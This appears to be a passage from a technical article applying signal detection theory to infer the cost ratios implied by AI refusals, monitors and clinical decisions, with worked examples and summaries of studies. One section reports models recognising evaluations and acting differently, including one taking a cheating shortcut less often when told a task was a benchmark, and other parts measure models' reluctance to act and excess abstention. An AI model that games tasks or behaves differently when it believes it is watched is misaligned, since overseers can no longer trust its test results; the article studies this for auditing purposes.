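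The correction makes the calculation possible but doesn't add the missing information. Suppose a chatbot refuses all 50 harmful requests in a test and 5 of 50 harmless ones. The corrected rates give a beta of 0.14, which on this balanced test implies a cost ratio of about 7. If the test has 500 requests of each kind and the chatbot again refuses all the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones, the implied cost ratio is over 50. Most of that difference comes from the 0.5 in the correction. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested three frontier models on only 28 to 30 requests each, few enough that the correction can have a large effect.

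### From beta to a cost ratio

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request is harmful equal the odds before anyone looks at it multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. The odds beforehand are base rate/(1 − base rate), and the likelihood ratio at the line is beta. A system that minimises expected cost puts its line where the odds of harm equal C_FA/C_miss, which is the break-even probability written as odds. Solving for beta gives

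optimal beta = [(1 − base rate)/base rate] × (C_FA/C_miss).

As before, each cost is the extra cost of an error over the correct decision. An observer who believes that the line is optimal can rearrange the formula to find the cost ratio:

cost ratio = [(1 − base rate)/base rate] / beta.

For the filter with 8 hits and 50 false alarms, z(H) is 0.84 and z(FA) is −1.64, so d′ is 2.48, c is 0.40 and beta is 2.69. The odds against harm are 99 to 1, so the cost ratio is 99/2.69, or about 37, which lies inside the earlier range. The limits of that range come from the slopes of the straight lines that join the filter's point on the ROC curve to the curve's two ends, where the filter blocks nothing or everything. Assuming normal distributions gives the slope at the point itself, which lies between those two slopes.

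Take a system with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. Its d′ is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56, its c is 0 and its beta is 1. The cost ratio this implies depends entirely on the traffic for which we assume the threshold is optimal.

| Base rate of harmful requests | Odds against harm | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced benchmark) | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 99 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 999 |

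Psychologists call a c of 0 neutral or unbiased, which is fair if harmful and harmless requests are equally common. But when 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a system with a c of 0 behaves as if one miss were as bad as 999 false alarms.

### Why the line alone doesn't fix the costs

The two numbers H and FA determine two quantities, d′ and c. As Landy points out, they cannot also determine the base rate the observer expects or the costs the observer has in mind. Beta depends on the product of the odds against harm and C_FA/C_miss, so a change in one factor can cancel a change in the other.

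Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, show this with simulated observers who judge whether faces are angry. In one setting, only 30% of faces are angry, and a correct answer earns 10 points while an error loses 10. In another, half the faces are angry, but a false alarm loses 15 points and a miss only 1. The best criterion, c, is 0.4 in both settings. Someone who saw only the judgements could not tell whether angry faces were rare or false alarms lost more points than misses.

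The ambiguity can even reverse which error seems worse. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, try to "reverse engineer" the values behind the scientific convention of accepting a 5% false-alarm rate. If an experiment has a d′ of 2, beta at that threshold is 3.63. If half of the hypotheses scientists test are true, the convention treats a false alarm as 3.63 times as bad as a miss. If only 1 in 11 is true, the odds against are 10 to 1, and the same convention treats a miss as 2.75 times as bad as a false alarm (10/3.63). Kaivanto and Steel stress that these are "as if" values and not necessarily the scientists' motives.

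The odds are easy to invert. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, Scurich, John and Burns consider which air passengers should get quicker screening, so acting means waving someone through as low-risk. In their example, wrongly speeding someone through is three times as bad as wrongly holding someone back, and 25% of passengers are low-risk. Their formula gives a best beta of 3 × (0.75/0.25) = 9, but they report 1, which would be correct only if 75% of passengers were low-risk.

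As with the "poison" filter, a system's implied cost ratio can change when it moves to new traffic, even if its threshold stays the same. If developers set the threshold on a balanced test set and then release the system where harm is rare, an implied ratio of 99 may reflect a failure to adjust the threshold as much as any judgement about how bad misses are.

The adjustment can be very large, as Kaivanto and Steel show for tuberculosis. They find the best threshold for three populations, using a test with a d′ of 1 and a cost ratio of 400 taken from a 1971 study of doctors' judgements.

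| Population | Base rate | Best beta | False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.05% | 5.00 | 2% | 14% |
| Romania | 0.12% | 2.12 | 10% | 40% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia | 0.87% | 0.28 | 78% | 96% |

The costs are the same in every row. If doctors in Lusaka used the American threshold, their decisions would imply a cost ratio of about 23 instead of 400. Kaivanto and Steel make a similar argument about prisons, where tuberculosis is much more common than outside. Testing prisoners with the general population's threshold can amount to placing a lower value on their lives, even if nobody intended that.

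Comparing c between systems can also mislead, because the best c depends on ability. Since ln(beta) is c × d′, a system with a lower d′ needs a more extreme c to reach the same beta. Two monitors might both have a c of 0.5, but one has a d′ of 1 and the other a d′ of 3. Their betas are 1.65 and 4.48, so on traffic where 1% of cases are harmful, their implied cost ratios are 60 and 22. At a d′ of 0 the method fails, because beta is 1 whatever the value of c. A filter that blocks requests at random therefore has an implied cost ratio of 99 on the same traffic, whether it blocks 10% of them or 90%.

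All of this assumes that the system places its line optimally, and people often don't. Landy reports that in experiments with known payoffs and base rates, people typically move their line in the right direction but not far enough. On a balanced test where a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, someone who moved c only half as far as they should would have a beta of 0.32 instead of 0.1, and an observer would infer a cost ratio of about 3 instead of 10. One explanation is that people misjudge probabilities. Another is that they place the line well, but the noise in their evidence isn't normally distributed, so the experimenters' formula is wrong.

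### Testing for unequal variances

Scores may well vary more for harmful requests than for harmless ones, since some harmful requests are blatant and others are carefully disguised. Suppose harmless scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The table shows the results of the equal-variance formulas as the line rises.

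| Line | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | d′ from formula | Beta from formula | True likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 69.1% | 1.5 | 1.45 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 2.0 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 30.9% | 2.5 | 79 | 40 |

The filter seems to get better at telling requests apart, although only its line has moved. The formula's beta is also twice the true likelihood ratio in every row. With the line at 1 and a balanced test, the formula implies a cost ratio of about 0.7, but the correct ratio is about 1.4, so it misidentifies which error the filter treats as worse.

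We need several pairs of rates to detect this problem. If the scores are normally distributed, plotting z(H) against z(FA) gives a straight line whose slope is the harmless standard deviation divided by the harmful one. Equal variances give a slope of 1. In the table, z(H) changes by 0.5 for each step of 1 in z(FA), so the slope is 0.5. If the points follow a curve instead of a straight line, the scores aren't normally distributed.

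For a classifier with a visible score, an auditor can get these points by trying different thresholds. For a person or a chatbot, she can ask for a confidence rating from 1 to 5. She first counts ratings of 2 or more as flags, then 3 or more, and so on, which gives four pairs of rates from one set of answers. Landy warns against fitting the line by ordinary regression, because both coordinates contain sampling error, and suggests maximum likelihood instead. (With a chatbot, there is the further question of whether its ratings reflect the same evidence as its refusals.)

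Once the auditor knows the slope, she can correct beta by multiplying it by the slope, which is equivalent to dividing the cost ratio by the slope. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found slopes of 0.52 to 0.84 when three language models answered factual questions. If a safety filter had similar slopes, the uncorrected cost ratio would be too low by a factor of 1.2 to 1.9.

Unequal variances also mean that a single line is not strictly optimal. The wider curve is higher at both extremes, so the best rule flags both very high and very low scores. In the example, a request that scores below about −2.6 is more likely to come from the harmful group. Few requests of either kind score that low, so a filter with one line does almost as well here.

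### Other ways the estimate can fail

The curves may not be normal, even if their variances are equal. A logistic curve looks similar to a normal one but has heavier tails. For the filter with 8 hits and 50 false alarms, it gives a cost ratio of 30 instead of 37, a small change given how few harmful requests there were. The choice of curve matters more for systems that rarely raise false alarms. With an H of 50% and an FA of 0.1%, beta is about 118 under normal curves and 250 under logistic ones.

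Rare false alarms also make the estimate very sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful cases and flags 0.1% of harmless ones, so that beta is about 52. If 1 in 100 of the cases labelled harmless is really harmful, the monitor will flag most of those, and its measured false-alarm rate will rise to 1%. Beta then falls to 6.6, and at a base rate of 1% the implied cost ratio rises from 1.9 to 15. Labelling errors on this scale are plausible. Cacioli checked a sample of automatically marked answers by hand and found that the marking had missed 30.1% of the matches with a correct answer.

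A test set also has to be as difficult as the cases the system meets in use. Suppose a filter's line is at 2, harmless scores have a mean of 0, and the harmful requests in the test are so blatant that their mean is 4. Then c is 0 and beta is 1. If harmful requests in real traffic are subtler, with a mean of 2, the same line has a c of 1 and a beta of 7.4. At a base rate of 1%, the implied cost ratio is 99 in the first case and 13 in the second. Dong and colleagues argue that, for this reason, a criterion from a test with yes-or-no labels depends on that test's mix of examples, and researchers can't compare it across tests.

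Their alternative is a set of questions that each describe a situation and a tool. A fixed rule gives the evidence in each question a graded score, based on how much closer the tool would bring things to normal. Using a humidifier scores +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one. The criterion is the score at which a model answers "Yes" half the time, so every model's criterion is measured from the same zero point. But for 9 of the 21 models with the best-determined criteria, the share of "Yes" answers never reached half at any score, so their criteria come from extending a fitted curve. The scores measure how much a tool helps rather than the probability that using it is right, so they make criteria comparable but don't give a cost ratio.

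In the same experiment, Dong and colleagues also found a source of error unrelated to costs. They reversed some questions, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant acting. In 4 of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for the word "No".

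## Does the criterion stay the same when conditions change?

A model's preference for the word "No" changes its criterion, and therefore the cost ratio an observer recovers, even though the preference has nothing to do with how bad an error is. Other features of a test might do the same. If the criterion moves whenever someone rewords a question or adjusts a setting, the recovered ratio describes the model only under the conditions tested, and a company can't assume it will hold for real users.

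Because a language model usually has no threshold to look up, researchers change the conditions and measure its hit rate and false-alarm rate again.

### Stating a different base rate

The criterion should sometimes change. If the cases that warrant action become more common, a system whose costs for false alarms and misses stay fixed should act more readily, and signal detection theory predicts by how much. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this by asking language models whether a person or an AI had written each of a series of German texts, where answering "AI" counts as acting. The prompt gave the share of AI texts as 20%, 50% or 80%, while the texts stayed the same.

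The experiment used six open-weight models, each in a base version trained only to predict text and a post-trained version trained further as an assistant. With three sets of texts and two orders of the answer options, this gave 72 comparisons between the 20% and 80% prompts. The criterion moved in 48 of them, always towards answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever share the prompt stated, so the criterion had almost no room to move.

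Across all 72 comparisons, the criterion c changed by 1.19 on average and d′ by 0.14. The changes in d′ went in both directions, but 28 were too large for sampling error to explain. In the 14 comparisons where the model's answers varied enough under both prompts, c changed reliably every time and d′ only three times. The theory's separation of ability from readiness to act therefore held approximately.

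Irrelevant changes also moved the criterion. Swapping the order of the two answer options changed c by 0.78 on average. One base model, OLMo 2, labelled 89% of the short chat messages AI-written with one order and none with the other. Views about the costs of errors could not explain this difference. Laubrock concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and the prompt together, which is also consistent with the effect of system prompts on refusals.

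The models also adjusted by the wrong amount when the stated share of AI texts changed. Raising that share from 20% to 80% raises the odds that a text is AI-written from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. An ideal observer who believed the prompt would therefore add ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds of every text. The base models added 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six added 3.67 to 10.93, and the sixth, OLMo 3 Think, added 1.21.

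Either mistake would distort a recovered cost ratio. Suppose the stated share is true and a model's log-odds rise by s. The odds against an AI text then fall by a factor of 16, and the model's beta falls by a factor of e^s, so the implied cost ratio is multiplied by e^s/16.

| Rise in log-odds | Where it occurred | Implied cost ratio at 80%, relative to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | Least responsive base model | 1/13 as large |
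| 1.40 | Most responsive base model | 1/4 as large |
| 2.77 | Ideal observer | Unchanged |
| 3.67 | Smallest of the five large rises after post-training | 2.5 times as large |
| 10.93 | Largest rise after post-training | About 3,500 times as large |

The last figure is surely too high, because the calculation treats the model's log-odds as true probabilities. Post-trained models give more extreme log-odds in response to both the texts and the stated share. The difference between base and post-trained models is much smaller when measured against the spread among texts of the same kind. On that measure, the stated share moved the base models by 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations and the post-trained ones by 2.0 to 5.3. The prompt's wording also affected the size of the rise, which fell from 10.65 to 5.61 in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B when the prompt gave the human share first.

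An auditor can't estimate these models' implicit costs from their answers, because the answers barely separated AI text from human text. Many values of d′ were near zero, where beta is close to 1 whatever the criterion, and some were negative, which means that human texts looked more like AI to the model than AI texts did. Yet simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chat messages and 3.70 for textbook summaries, so the models contained information that their answers didn't use. An auditor who calculated the probability of AI authorship from the activations, and assumed that the model acted on it, would wrongly attribute the failure to use this information to the model's implicit costs.

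### Changing the temperature

A language model scores each possible next word. The software divides those scores by a setting called temperature, converts the results into probabilities, and uses them to pick a word at random. Higher temperatures make unlikely words more common. Temperature therefore seems to control the criterion, and Cacioli preregistered the prediction that changing it would shift c and leave discriminability unchanged.

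Three small models answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, giving 168,000 answers. The evidence for each answer was the average log-probability the model assigned to its words. A high-probability answer counted as a hit if it was correct and as a false alarm if it was wrong. The criterion here therefore describes confidence in an answer, not a decision to flag something.

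The prediction failed because discriminability changed as well. Cacioli measured it by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, this area grew by 0.071 to 0.146, which is more than the 0.016 treated as negligible on the basis of a simulation. The criterion also rose, from about −2.88 to about −1.40. The models got more questions wrong as the temperature rose. The base version of Llama-3-8B answered 59.2% of one question set correctly at a temperature of 0.1 and 33.6% at 2.0.

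Cacioli's explanation is that temperature changes the thing being judged. In an experiment on people, changing the reward for hearing a faint tone doesn't change the tone. But raising a language model's temperature may change its answer, along with that answer's probability and its chance of being right.

The size of the change depends on the measure, however. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the area under the curve rose from 0.738 to 0.809, but a version of d′ that allows for unequal variances rose only from 1.43 to 1.50, within the margin of error. The rise in c may not reflect a shift in the criterion. Cacioli sorted answers into probability bands with the same edges at all temperatures. If answers become less probable overall at high temperatures, fewer will clear any given edge, and c will rise even though the edge has not moved.

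The variances were unequal in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, but the size of the difference varied. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the slope rose from 0.52 at the lowest temperature to 0.65 at the highest, so the correction would multiply a cost ratio by 1.9 and 1.5 respectively. An auditor would therefore need to measure the slope again when conditions change.

Suppose a model decides whether to refuse a request with a single word, and its log-odds of refusing are L at temperature 1. At temperature T, it refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−L/T)). The tipping point is L = 0 at every temperature, but the error rates change. If L is 3 for every harmful request and 1 for every harmless one, the model refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 73% of the harmless ones at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, it refuses 82% and 62%. On a balanced test, the usual formulas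 give a cost ratio of about 3.3 at the lower temperature and 1.4 at the higher one, though only the randomness of the model's choice has changed. A test should therefore use the same temperature as the deployed system.

### Putting models on a common scale

Dong and colleagues built FlipAct, a set of questions about tools, to compare criteria between models. Each of its 1,880 main questions asks whether using a tool would be wise, and a rule calculates the strength of the evidence.

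The rule represents the situation as a whole number, v, with the desired state at 0. A very dry room might be −2 and a dangerously wet one +3. A tool moves the state by m steps, and the evidence score is

score = |v| − |v + m|,

which is how much closer to the desired state the tool leaves the room. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores 2 − 0 = +2 in the dry room and 3 − 5 = −2 in the wet one. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps scores −3 in the dry room and +3 in the wet one. "Yes" is correct whenever the score is above 0. Because both tools appear in both rooms, a model can't succeed just by knowing what a humidifier is for.

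Language models labelled what each tool does, so some labels may be wrong. But when the researchers altered the labels until a quarter of the answers changed, the models' rankings stayed the same and the criteria moved towards acting. Bad labels therefore can't explain a finding that models are reluctant to act.

For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of "Yes" answers at each score:

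P(Yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(score − τ))).

The slope, a, measures how sharply the model's answers depend on the evidence, so it corresponds to d′. The crossing point, τ, is the score at which the curve reaches one half, and it corresponds to the criterion. A positive τ means the model says "Yes" less often than the rule warrants.

Dong and colleagues fitted this curve to 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Within a model family, the slope generally rose with size, as expected of an ability. In Qwen3, for example, it rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. The researchers could determine the crossing point well for only 21 of the models run without step-by-step reasoning, and it was positive for 18 of those 21. Because half the answers in each situation should be "Yes", those 18 models behaved as if using a tool wrongly were worse than failing to use a helpful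 one, which corresponds to a cost ratio below 1.

Model size didn't determine the crossing point. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10. Replacing one with the other would have reversed which error the system seemed to treat as worse, perhaps without the operator knowing.

The crossing point can't be converted directly into a cost ratio, because Dong and colleagues found that it closely tracks c divided by d′, whereas beta depends on c multiplied by d′. For example, a model with a d′ of 1 and a c of 0.5 has the same crossing point, about 1.5, as a model with a d′ of 2 and a c of 1, but on a balanced test their implied cost ratios are 0.61 and 0.14. The models they tested also responded to the direction of the evidence but hardly at all to its strength. None said "Yes" reliably more often to a tool that helped by three steps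 than to one that helped by one step. They therefore rely only on the sign of a crossing point and its rank among the others.

The reversed questions, in which "No" means acting, show how much of a model's apparent reluctance to act comes from a preference for the word "No". A preference of size b raises the crossing point by b in the original wording and lowers it by b in the reversed one. If a model scores +3 in the first and −2 in the second, the average, 0.5, is its reluctance to act, and half the difference, 2.5, is its preference for "No". In three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, the preference was between 3 and 4, and the remaining reluctance was within 1 of zero. The other 12 models tested this way were still reluctant to act after the correction.

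A safety test with a single wording could easily confuse a tendency to answer "No" with the weight a model puts on misses. If the test asks "Is this request harmful?", a model that tends to answer "No" will let too much through and appear to put little weight on misses. If the test asks "Is this request safe?", the same model will block too much and appear to put a lot of weight on misses.

Even a carefully measured criterion may not carry over to another task. Dong and colleagues compared FlipAct with four other benchmarks on when to act, using 18 models. A model's slope on FlipAct predicted its d′ on three of the four. Its crossing point was almost unrelated to its criterion, c, on three of the four, with a correlation of −0.01 on When2Call, which tests when to call an outside tool. The correlation was 0.51 on the remaining benchmark, which concerns calling software functions, but this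 result depended on three models.

This is strong evidence against assigning a model one cost ratio for all its work, but weaker evidence that its criterion is arbitrary. Calling a function, asking a user for more information and switching on a dehumidifier have different consequences, so even a model that weighed costs perfectly would have a different criterion for each.

### Moving the criterion without changing ability

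If the criterion is separate from discriminability, a developer should be able to change one without changing the other. Dong and colleagues first tried activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations as it generates an answer. They derived the vector from the difference in activations between the model's "Yes" and "No" answers.

On When2Call, steering lowered the criterion of all five models in the main experiment. The largest effect was on one of the Mistral-Small releases, where c fell from 0.39 to −0.13 and the tool-call rate rose from 37% to 55%. But the researchers had chosen the steering strength that lowered c most while keeping d′ within 25% of its original value, which makes an effect easier to find. For phi-4, the effect disappeared when they chose the strength on half of the examples and measured the effect on the other half. In a wider set of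 16 models, 11 moved significantly towards acting, but only 4 of those also passed both checks that the vector's effect was specific.

A second method gave clearer results. The researchers trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves on half of the FlipAct questions, then removed the steering and tested them on the other half.

| Model | Crossing point before | Crossing point after | Slope before | Slope after |
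|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +2.33 | −2.11 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.88 | +0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| gemma-3-12b | +2.17 | +0.30 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +3.47 | +0.19 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

No change in slope was statistically significant, although for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small the data can't rule out a real change. Training on copies steered in a random direction moved the crossing point at most a fifth as far.

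When Qwen3-8B's criterion shifted, its fitted probability of approving a tool that helps by one step rose from 35% to 85%, and its probability of approving one that does harm by one step rose from 17% to 65%. Accuracy rose only from 60% to 64%. A developer who compared two versions of a model on accuracy alone could miss a reversal in how the model trades false alarms against misses.

The shift carried over to six other benchmarks. In all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could score, c moved towards acting. Yet a model's criterion on FlipAct doesn't predict its criterion elsewhere. Both findings could hold if each model has a general readiness to act, each test adds its own offset, and training changes only the general readiness.

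Part of what carried over was a greater tendency to say "Yes". To find out how much, Dong and colleagues trained two more models to imitate copies whose only change was a higher probability of saying "Yes". On two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers, these two models shifted less than the models trained on steered copies, although one still showed half to three quarters of the effect.

Whether the shift helped depended on how often the model already acted. On benchmarks where a model had acted too rarely, its balanced accuracy rose by up to six percentage points. Mistral-Small lost about ten points on a test where it already acted in nearly every warranted case, because the shift could add little except false alarms.

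### When a model recognises the test

An auditor can't easily remove one difference between a test and real use, which is that the model is being tested, and recent models often recognise this. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

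A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points to a more informative figure from Anthropic's audit of the same model. In 43% of transcripts, evidence from the model's internal activations linked its treatment of the situation as a test to a substantive choice it made, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how these choices changed, in either direction or size.

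The inferred cost ratio can change between settings even when the system's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones does not. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones in a test, but 80% and 10% in use. Its d′, which measures that ability, is 2.12 in both settings. If 1% of real requests are harmful, the test results imply a cost ratio of 158, while its behaviour in use implies a ratio of 62. An auditor with only the test results would overestimate the ratio in use by a factor of about 2.5.

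The evidence on direction is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could cheat on. The model took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). This was one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but it suggests that a newer model's improvement over an older one can be larger in tests than in use.

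Hsu and Arnesen (2026), at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied how AI agents respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations from real use. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation had no significant effect. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its performance substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

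If refusals work in the same way, the criterion measured in a test will depend on what the model infers the test is for. A plainly dangerous request looks like a test of safety, and an innocent question containing an alarming word looks like a test of excessive refusal. A model that identified both tests correctly would refuse more of the dangerous requests and fewer of the innocent questions than it does in use. The test would then overestimate d′, and its estimate of c could be too high or too low.

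Awareness of being tested does not affect all models equally. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which this awareness changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions, and others in which adding or removing explicit statements of awareness had little or no effect on open-weight reasoning models. A model may also recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in all six models it examined, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activations to tell test prompts from ordinary ones.

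*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this problem "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". The best available check is a comparison like Hsu and Arnesen's. An auditor can match decisions from real use with test cases of similar difficulty and see whether the criterion is the same in both. This requires records of real use, which outside auditors often don't have, and someone must still judge which real cases warranted action.

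## How is a cost ratio recovered from stated probabilities and decisions?

Laidlaw and Russell's method needs the probability of harm in every case, which an auditor rarely has. With a language model, the auditor can ask for it. In May 2026, Yamin, Tang, Horvitz and Wilder published a method that does this for language models that can diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. For each patient, they collect the model's stated probability and, separately, its decision. They then look for the costs that best explain the decisions, given those probabilities.

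Using the model's own stated probabilities prevents its mistaken beliefs from distorting the estimated cost ratio. But the auditor then has to assume that the model acts on the probabilities it reports. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* makes the same assumption about emergency referrals.

### Asking for a probability and a decision

The researchers first give the model a short description of a patient, with details such as age group and heart-scan findings, and ask for the probability of a particular condition. In a new conversation, they give the same description and ask whether the model can decide if the patient is likely to have the condition, and what it would answer if it had to decide. If the model answers "No" to the first question, they record a deferral. Otherwise they record its answer to the second. They use separate conversations so that the model doesn't see its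 stated probability when it decides.

The wording of the second prompt, whether the patient "is likely to" have the condition, is a weakness. Someone who took it literally would say yes whenever the probability was above one half, so their decisions would imply a cost ratio of 1 however much they feared a missed illness. Asking whether to treat the patient or order a scan would test costs more directly.

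### From decisions to costs

Diagnosing the illness counts as acting here. Besides C_FA and C_miss, the method uses C_D, the cost of deferring, which is the same whether or not the patient is ill. If the model reports a probability p, the expected costs are

- diagnose: (1 − p) × C_FA
- rule out: p × C_miss
- defer: C_D.

A perfectly consistent model would always choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Language models are less regular than that, so the researchers use a logit model, a standard tool in economics for choices that are only partly predictable. It gives each option the probability

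P(option) = e^(−λ × expected cost of the option) / (the sum of the same expression over all three options).

The number λ measures how strongly costs influence the model's choice. If λ is 0, all three options are equally likely, and as λ grows, the lowest-cost option becomes nearly certain. The likelihood of a set of costs is the product, over all patients, of the probability that this formula gives to the model's decision. The recovered costs are the ones with the highest likelihood.

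Only the ratios between these costs can be interpreted. λ and the costs appear in the formula only as a product, so costs of 1, 5 and 0.5 with a λ of 4 give the same probabilities as costs of 2, 10 and 1 with a λ of 2. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* explains that the data can identify only such products, which is why analysts usually set the scale to 1. Large fitted costs may therefore mean only that the model chooses very consistently. Dividing one cost by another cancels λ and leaves two numbers, the cost ratio (C_miss/C_FA) and the deferral ratio (C_D/C_FA).

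### A worked example

Suppose a model can only refer a patient or not, and an auditor collects the following answers.

| Patient | Stated probability of illness | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | Don't refer |
| B | 0.05 | Don't refer |
| C | 0.08 | Don't refer |
| D | 0.12 | Don't refer |
| E | 0.18 | Refer |
| F | 0.25 | Refer |
| G | 0.35 | Don't refer |
| H | 0.50 | Refer |
| I | 0.70 | Refer |
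| J | 0.90 | Refer |

Without patient G, the model starts referring at a stated probability somewhere between 0.12 and 0.18. Its cost ratio is therefore between 4.6 and 7.3, and the midpoint probability, 0.15, gives a ratio of 5.7.

Patient G doesn't fit this pattern. The model referred E at 0.18, so its break-even probability must be at most 0.18, but it didn't refer G at 0.35, so the break-even probability must be above 0.35. No cost ratio satisfies both conditions. If we required every decision to fit, one odd decision in ten would force us to conclude that the model has no cost ratio.

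The logit model treats G as a lapse. With two options, the formula reduces to

log-odds of referring = λ × [p × C_miss − (1 − p) × C_FA].

The best fit to the ten decisions has λ × C_FA = 2.56 and λ × C_miss = 7.51, which gives a miss-to-false-alarm cost ratio of 2.9 and a break-even probability of 0.254. The fitted chance of not referring G is 28%, so the decision not to refer it is surprising but possible.

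One lapse has therefore halved the estimate, from 5.7 to 2.9. The estimate is also very uncertain because there are only ten patients. An approximate 95% interval for the break-even probability runs from 0.07 to 0.44, which corresponds to cost ratios from about 13 down to 1.3. As in inverse decision theory, the patients near the break-even probability provide most of the information. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gives the weight of each choice in a logit model as its predicted probability times one minus that probability. Here, this weight is about 170 times larger for F than for J.

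If the model had referred G too, its decisions would have been perfectly consistent. A larger λ would then always fit better, and the fitted costs would grow without limit. In that case the auditor should report the range from 4.6 to 7.3, because any single figure within it would depend on where the software stopped.

### The cost of deferring

A third option replaces the single break-even probability with two boundaries. Measure all costs in false alarms, and let R be the cost ratio and D the deferral ratio. Ruling out the illness is cheaper than deferring when p × R is below D, and diagnosing it is cheaper than deferring when 1 − p is below D. The model should therefore

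- rule out the illness if p is below D/R
- defer if p is between D/R and 1 − D
- diagnose the illness if p is above 1 − D.

With a cost ratio R of 10 and a deferral ratio D of 0.5, for example, the model should rule out the illness below 5%, diagnose it above 50% and defer in between. If both errors cost the same, the boundaries are symmetrical, which is known as Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a classifier with a deferral cost of 0.2, which should decline to answer when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. Deferring is never worthwhile if D is at least R/(1 + R), which is about 0.91 when R is 10.

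An observer can also calculate D and R from the probabilities at which a model changes its decision. If the model stops ruling out the illness when its probability reaches 2% and starts diagnosing it at 80%, then D is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and R is 0.2/0.02 = 10.

Recovering the cost ratio from these decisions requires a model that sometimes doesn't defer. Suppose it defers on every patient, and its stated probabilities run from 3% to 90%. A deferral ratio of 0.02 explains all of these decisions equally well whether the cost ratio is 1 or 100. The decisions show that the model assigns a low cost to deferring, but they reveal almost nothing about how it weighs misses against false alarms. The model gives a forced answer even when it defers, so an auditor might learn more by fitting a two-option decision model to the forced answers alone.

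A habit of deferring can also look like a low cost of deferring. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fitted a similar curve to the choices of Gemma 27B, a language model that could answer a question or abstain. The experimenters varied how confident they told the model it should be before answering. When the model's confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 53.5%. A perfectly calibrated model would have reached that point at 80%, so Gemma abstained too readily. Because the experimenters set the threshold, they could estimate a general bias towards abstaining separately from the randomness of the choices. The diagnosis study's basic prompt states no threshold to compare with, so any such bias ends up in the deferral ratio.

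### How well the recovered costs fit

Yamin, Tang, Horvitz and Wilder tested four model configurations: GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout. These models date from 2025 and stronger ones have since appeared, so the method is of more lasting interest than the figures. The patients came from large sets of real records for structural heart disease and diabetes, and from probability models built by clinicians for fever and colic in children.

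They measured the fit with a consistency score, the share of cases in which the model chose the option with the lowest expected cost, given the recovered costs and the relevant probability. They calculated the same score using costs that the models themselves proposed, both for a condition in general and for each patient.

| Model | Recovered costs | Model's own general costs | Model's own costs for each patient |
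|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

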